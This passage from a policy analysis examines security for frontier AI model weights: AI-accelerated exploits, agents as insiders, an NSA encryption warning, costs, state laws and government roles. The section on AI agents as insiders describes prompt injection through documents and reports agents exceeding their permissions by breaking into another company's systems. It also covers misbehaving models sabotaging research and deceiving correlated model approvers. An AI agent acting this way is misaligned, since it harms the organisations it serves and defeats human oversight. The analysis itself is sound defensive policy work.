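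The gang can also attack after a patch is released but before the developer installs it. SL3's deadlines of two to seven days for critical updates were demanding when an exploit took weeks to build, but they leave systems exposed for days if an exploit takes hours. The gang can try many of the developer's suppliers at once, looking for one that falls short of SL3.

AI helps less once the gang is inside. An employee's stolen login doesn't give access to the weights unless a colleague approves the request. The gang has money for a bribe, but it needs one employee who will take it and another who will approve the request. With an egress limit, copying out even a compressed file still takes days, and no model can make the connection faster. There is also little sign that newer models are better at evading detection during those days. Opening a server in a guarded data centre is as hard as before.

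AI therefore weakens some SL3 measures much faster than others. Update deadlines and the malware signatures used by many security products work partly because attackers' labour is scarce. Limiting output, keeping fewer copies of the weights and requiring second approvals also hinder highly skilled attackers, unless a software flaw lets them switch the controls off. RAND calls for hardware-enforced output limits only at SL4, but zero-days that are easy to find are a good reason to require them at SL3.

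### The developer's head start

AI companies can reply that they have the strongest models before any attacker does, so they can use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks on copies of its internal systems as a measure of the model's ability, but a security team can also use the results of such a test to decide where to look for flaws in the real systems.

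The best-documented repairs, such as Mozilla's to Firefox, are to software made by organisations other than the AI companies. AI companies also benefit from such repairs, because the security of their weights depends on other firms' software and data centres, including those of Google and Microsoft, which are both Glasswing partners.

The head start is short, however. Rosen and Covino put Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and Glasswing's lead over open-weight models may have lasted only five. A developer has to find and repair nearly everything in that time. Suppose its systems have 100 flaws that an attacker's next model could find. If the developer finds 90% of them and repairs 80% of those in time, the number left is

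100 − (100 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 28.

If it manages 99% at both stages, about two remain. The percentages are invented, but they show why many repairs can still leave an attacker with enough.

Old code makes such thoroughness difficult. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. He wants DARPA to develop tools that rewrite old programs to make them safer, and mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Either could remove whole classes of flaws, so the company wouldn't have to find each flaw individually.

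Organisations can also be slow to install a protection that already exists. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address records from forgery. The US government required federal agencies to install it by December 2009, and almost 17 years later public scans still find federal domains without it. An AI company should be able to move faster than a government, but it can't repair everything itself, and new software does not fix a weakness in a chip's design.

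Nevo cites figures that complicate his own claim that defenders are slow. The share of companies with AI-powered security management systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. Adoption was fast, but buying a product is a much smaller change than rebuilding a network around it.

### AI agents as insiders

An agent that repairs a company's code needs permission to read and change it, and one that runs experiments needs access to computing clusters and perhaps to the model it is studying. Such agents resemble employees with valid logins. The unmonitored agents in Anthropic's August report had this kind of access to very sensitive machines.

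An outsider may be able to mislead an agent with text, even though it has no debts to exploit or family to threaten. A document or data set can contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. An agent may also exceed its permissions without an outsider's help, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Copies of the same model share its weaknesses, which matters when a company relies on second approvals. Suppose each of two employees has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is

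0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

If both approvers are copies of one model and whatever deceives one always deceives the other, the chance of deceiving both stays at 2%, which is 50 times higher than if they were deceived independently. A second approval adds much more protection when it comes from a person or a very different model.

In their draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues classify misbehaving or compromised models as insiders. They argue that defences against state attackers largely cover this threat too. That is reasonable for theft, because a cap on outgoing data slows a person and an agent equally. It is less convincing for sabotage, because an agent that writes research code can damage the work without sending anything out.

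The draft also requires AI agents to run experiments in confined environments outside the sealed enclaves that hold the weights. A model can run only if its weights are inside an enclave, but the agent's programs don't need to be able to read them. Data from outside must also wait in an isolated area for automated checks and human review, partly to catch text meant to manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such text when a sophisticated attacker has written it.

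Rosen and Covino want US federal agencies to give each AI agent its own identifier, so that the agencies can set its permissions, record its actions and withdraw its access. AI companies could do the same. If an agent uses an employee's login, it is harder to tell afterwards which of them copied a file.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators and suppliers of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. Quantum computers are still in development but could break much of today's encryption. The NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems now in use. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

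The agencies did not say which companies made the discoveries, which methods were affected or what an attack would cost. Gupta writes that officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed code-breaking software, which goes beyond the official statements. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) links the warning to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, but no practical attack. However, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official's account fits the NSA's guidance better, because the agency still tells everyone to adopt those standards.

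Cryptography engineers disagree about what the NSA knows. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, yet it still accepts RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Hurst replies that earlier NSA guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA, so the agency might have given the same guidance without any new attack. Valsorda also points out that the NSA now permits a widely available combination of old and new methods that it used to discourage. This change is good evidence that the NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't show which method is weak.

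For model weights, the danger lies mostly in how companies exchange keys and check signatures, which is what the methods on the NSA's list are used for. Companies normally use a different kind of encryption for the stored file. But if a developer sent weights to a data centre over a connection that relied on a weakened method, someone who had recorded the transfer could later work out the key and read the file. An egress limit would not help, because the developer itself sent the data. Upgrading the connection next year doesn't protect a recording made today, as Hurst notes of encrypted traffic in general. The recording would lose some value as newer models appeared.

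Forged signatures could do more immediate harm, because they would let an attacker impersonate a server or approve a malicious software update. The draft SL5 Standard allows only signed code to run near the weights, and confidential computing relies on signed reports to prove that a chip is genuine. An attacker who could forge those signatures might pass off a program that copies weights as approved code, or an ordinary computer as a protected one. The attacker would still have to reach the right network.

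The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites. That guards against a flaw in one supplier's product, but not against a weakness in a mathematical method that both use.

Replacing the affected methods takes time, because a new signature system protects a machine only once the machine stops accepting the old one. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement. AI companies ordering chips and building data centres have a strong reason to ask whether they can change the encryption later.

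The discoveries also make AI companies more attractive targets. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal any code-breaking methods the companies find. A written method could be short enough to fit within any egress limit, and a stolen copy of the model that found it might find others. Spies who have stored years of encrypted messages could use such a method to read them. Such a method would become less useful as organisations changed their encryption, but the deadlines for the US government's most important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, according to Matishak and Martin.

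## What would stronger security cost, and who should require it?

Even people who want much stronger protection for model weights don't know what it would cost, and most of the available figures are guesses. Rosen and Covino propose that US agencies and industry build a small protected system for running models, partly to find out how expensive the most advanced measures are.

### Money, time and slower research

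Nevo gives the largest figure. He thinks full-scale data centres at SL5, the level meant to resist the most capable states, would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of this would pay for security and how much any data centre for training frontier models would cost anyway. He would start with small prototypes that can run a model but not pre-train one. The government could use them to test equipment and train staff. It could also move a model there in an emergency, if the need to protect it became clear only after training.

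The few measurements, such as the vendor tests of confidential computing described earlier, cover a small part of the cost of stronger security. They leave out shielded buildings, guards and the work of replacing researchers' tools.

Secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months, as War on the Rocks (2025) points out. Nevo's national programme would need two to three years of coordinated government work. A company that waits until it has a model that a state would do its utmost to steal will therefore protect it too late. Waiting may also cost more, if Gladstone AI is right that owners can't upgrade some of the new data centres later. Nevo suggests developing the tools now, before requiring anyone to use them, which costs money but doesn't slow research.

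Isolating systems and restricting access would slow research. Rosen expects this but gives no figure, and the figure matters a great deal. Suppose the restrictions slow a company's research by 10%, and the company leads its foreign rivals by seven months. Each year, the slowdown costs it 1.2 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the restrictions pay for themselves when they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by at least

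1.2 months ÷ 7 months ≈ 17 percentage points.

If the slowdown is only 2%, a reduction of about 3 points is enough. These inputs are invented, and the calculation counts only the lost lead. Counting the harm a thief could do with the model would justify a bigger slowdown.

Staff vetting has no published price either. Nevo wants CISA to design the screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for US security clearances. He notes that this may require exceptions to employment law, and that the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offer a precedent. AI companies recruit worldwide, so a company whose checks take months could lose good candidates to a less careful rival.

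### Why companies may spend too little

A developer bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its model. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a back door in an AI system for use in a future war. The back door doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

The same applies to theft. Suppose that $500 million a year of extra security would reduce the yearly chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The yearly benefits are then

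to the company: 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million

to everyone: 0.05 × $24 billion = $1.2 billion.

The spending is worthwhile for society but loses the company $300 million a year. These numbers are also invented, but the problem arises whenever the price is higher than the benefit to the company and lower than the benefit to society.

Competition also discourages companies from strengthening security. A company that slows its research to protect its weights may stay ahead of a foreign rival that is seven months behind but lose its lead over an American one that is only weeks behind. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom. A rule that applied to all American companies would remove most of the disadvantage, though it would not bind foreign competitors.

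Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, since they too want to prevent Chinese dominance and technical disasters. Nevo agrees that companies have a strong incentive to protect their intellectual property, and the weights are probably their most valuable property.

A company's incentive to protect its weights depends on who might steal them. It would lose customers if a gang published the weights, but it might lose none if an intelligence service used a stolen copy in secret, even though the public could suffer far more. Self-interest should therefore lead companies to protect their weights reasonably well against criminals but too little against states. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, fit this pattern, though the technical difficulty of reaching a higher level could also explain them.

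When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 should stop a lone professional attacker. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for equivalent models. Both companies may have changed their plans since then.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

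### What laws and voluntary accords ask

Several laws now mention the security of weights, but none of them names a level of protection comparable to RAND's.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it asks about weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office |
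| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | A security goal that names the attackers the company intends to stop | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A published description of how they secure unreleased weights | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | The state attorney general and a new state office |
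| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | An independent auditor every year, and the state attorney general |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Nothing specific | An outside auditor, with no common method |

The EU AI Act sets the most direct duty by requiring adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, partly explains what the duty requires. A company's security goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, so it has some freedom to decide whether to plan for foreign states. Anthropic signed the Code, but its own standard excludes insiders who can access the weights. The AI Office would have to judge whether Anthropic's other measures against insiders are enough.

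California's law is mainly about disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This should cover commercial models as well as internal ones, because a company can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could truthfully state that it guards only against criminals. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a developer may also leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

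The law's reporting rule has a more serious gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model may therefore have nothing to report under this heading until someone is hurt or killed, when the authorities can do little about the theft.

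New York's legislature originally went further. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) described the RAISE Act, which had passed but was not yet law, as requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. That would have let the state bring a case against a company for having poor security, not only for failing to describe it. The final version is closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the core duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws are substantially the same.

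Illinois differs mainly in who checks compliance. It is the first US state to make large developers hire an independent firm for a yearly compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. An auditor can therefore catch a company that breaks its promises, but can't make it strengthen weak ones.

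Illinois may also close the reporting gap. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists unauthorised access to weights among the events that companies must report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It does not mention any requirement that the access cause injury.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company its rule covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

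The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls should monitor a model's abilities and keep it from hacking other people's systems. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention people who might steal the model.

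The accord creates no legal duty. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could include standards for the security of weights. The text also says that a law may make sense later.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a federal law that lets agencies set and enforce formal standards for companies. This would fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let each developer choose its own standard. It would also let an agency tighten the requirements as attackers improve, without waiting for a new law.

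### What governments offer, and what companies want from them

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the companies need classified threat assessments and expertise from the government. In their memo, she and Covino ask the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and the data centres that hold weights, so that it can help detect intruders. Participation would be voluntary. They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main group of AI testers, a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year. That minimum is well under 1% of Nevo's "tens of billions", even on the lowest reading of his figure.

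Under Nevo's more demanding programme, the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' logins, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found. Commercial testers can't imitate a state's secret methods, so these exercises would provide evidence about SL4 and SL5 that nobody has today. The government would also share anti-tampering protections it has so far kept to itself, and speed up clearances so that companies' security staff could read classified warnings.

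In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and a classified test of models' abilities, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the order asks developers to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The NSA has taken a key role in this testing, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Measuring what a model can do helps officials decide which weights most need protection, but the tests don't protect the weights.

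A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee, which deals mainly with Chinese open-weight models and distillation, recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The administration has also agreed to share information about distillation with companies, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

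The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities, according to congressional testimony by the forum's director, Chris Meserole, in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). He wants the government to clarify what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information that a company voluntarily gave to an agency. Both requests are reasonable, because a company that fears a lawsuit or bad publicity is less likely to disclose a break-in.

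Meserole also says that new AI abilities don't require new security practices, since access controls, layered defences and attack exercises already work for other systems. This is largely true up to SL3, and companies should finish putting those practices in place first. The argument is less convincing for the levels meant to stop states, where protecting a model that serves customers is still a research problem. The Forum's members would also have to pay for any stricter rules.

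### What a few months are worth

Expensive protection may seem pointless if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. AISI's tests of open-weight models and Rosen and Covino's estimate for Chinese AI, both described earlier, put the lag behind frontier models at roughly four to eight months. At the end of July, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues to expect a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by the end of the year or early 2027. If Anthropic was right about GLM-5.3, that equivalent arrived in September.

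Protecting model weights therefore gives defenders more time to fix flaws. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, the White House based its strategy on that idea, hoping that American organisations would fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Volunteer maintainers were patching roughly 100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported each month. At that pace, a theft that gave attackers the model five months early would leave them about 500 more unpatched flaws. Each month of delay would help more if patching were faster, but it helps little with equipment that nobody updates.

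Time is worth more when a model speeds up research. Take Banerjee's imagined model, which makes AI research five times faster. A company that had it to itself for seven months would make

7 months × 5 = 35 months

of progress at the old pace, almost three years. A thief who copied the model in the first week would share nearly all of that advantage.

The same reasoning suggests that a company can save money by relaxing its protection of a model once an equally dangerous one is free to download. The EU's Code of Practice exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are public. But companies should compare models on each dangerous ability separately, because an open model can match a closed one on average and still be worse at building exploits.

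The gap between American and Chinese models can also change. The House report finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the gap is short partly because American companies failed to prevent distillation, and better protection against copying would lengthen it. Stealing a model's weights would close the gap immediately for the thief.

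### Secrecy and concentrated power

Guarding a model closely can also keep out people who would find its faults. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from technology companies, argues that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that they give a few providers control of critical technology. Open weights let many researchers find and fix problems. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells chips to people who run open models. But OpenAI, which sells closed models, has also urged the US government not to restrict open ones.

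Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. He disputes that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, arguing that nobody can monitor how people use them. He opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, thought restrictions on publishing weights could keep dangerous abilities from hostile countries but would impede transparency.

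Much of this argument is about whether developers may publish their weights, and a duty to protect weights that a company has chosen to keep secret doesn't stop anyone from publishing. The duty does make outside research on closed models harder, since many tools for studying a model require the full weights. Outside researchers could instead submit programs that run beside the weights and return only results, an arrangement SL3 already includes for the company's own staff. This is slower, and the company controls who gets access. A law could guarantee access for qualified researchers, so that a developer couldn't use security as an excuse to turn away its critics.

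The objection about power is harder to answer, because stronger security would give governments more influence over AI companies. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes control over AI policy shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, which many people find illiberal and dangerous. Events in June 2026 gave them some reason for concern. The administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved customers one by one (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

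The administration then developed its testing framework largely in private, as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected in a joint letter that Congress needed to see the framework to write a law, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

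These cases concern the release of models, but rules on weight security could develop the same way if officials settle them privately with each company. The government can instead publish its standard, as RAND and the SL5 Task Force have done with their detailed requirements, and keep secret only the specific weaknesses it finds and the intelligence behind its warnings. Congress is the best body to require this security, because state legislatures can't order the NSA to test a company or share what it knows. An agency could then write the technical standard for each class of attacker, and independent inspectors could check whether companies meet it. If the agency had no power to decide who may use a model, a company could accept inspections without giving officials control over its choice of customers.
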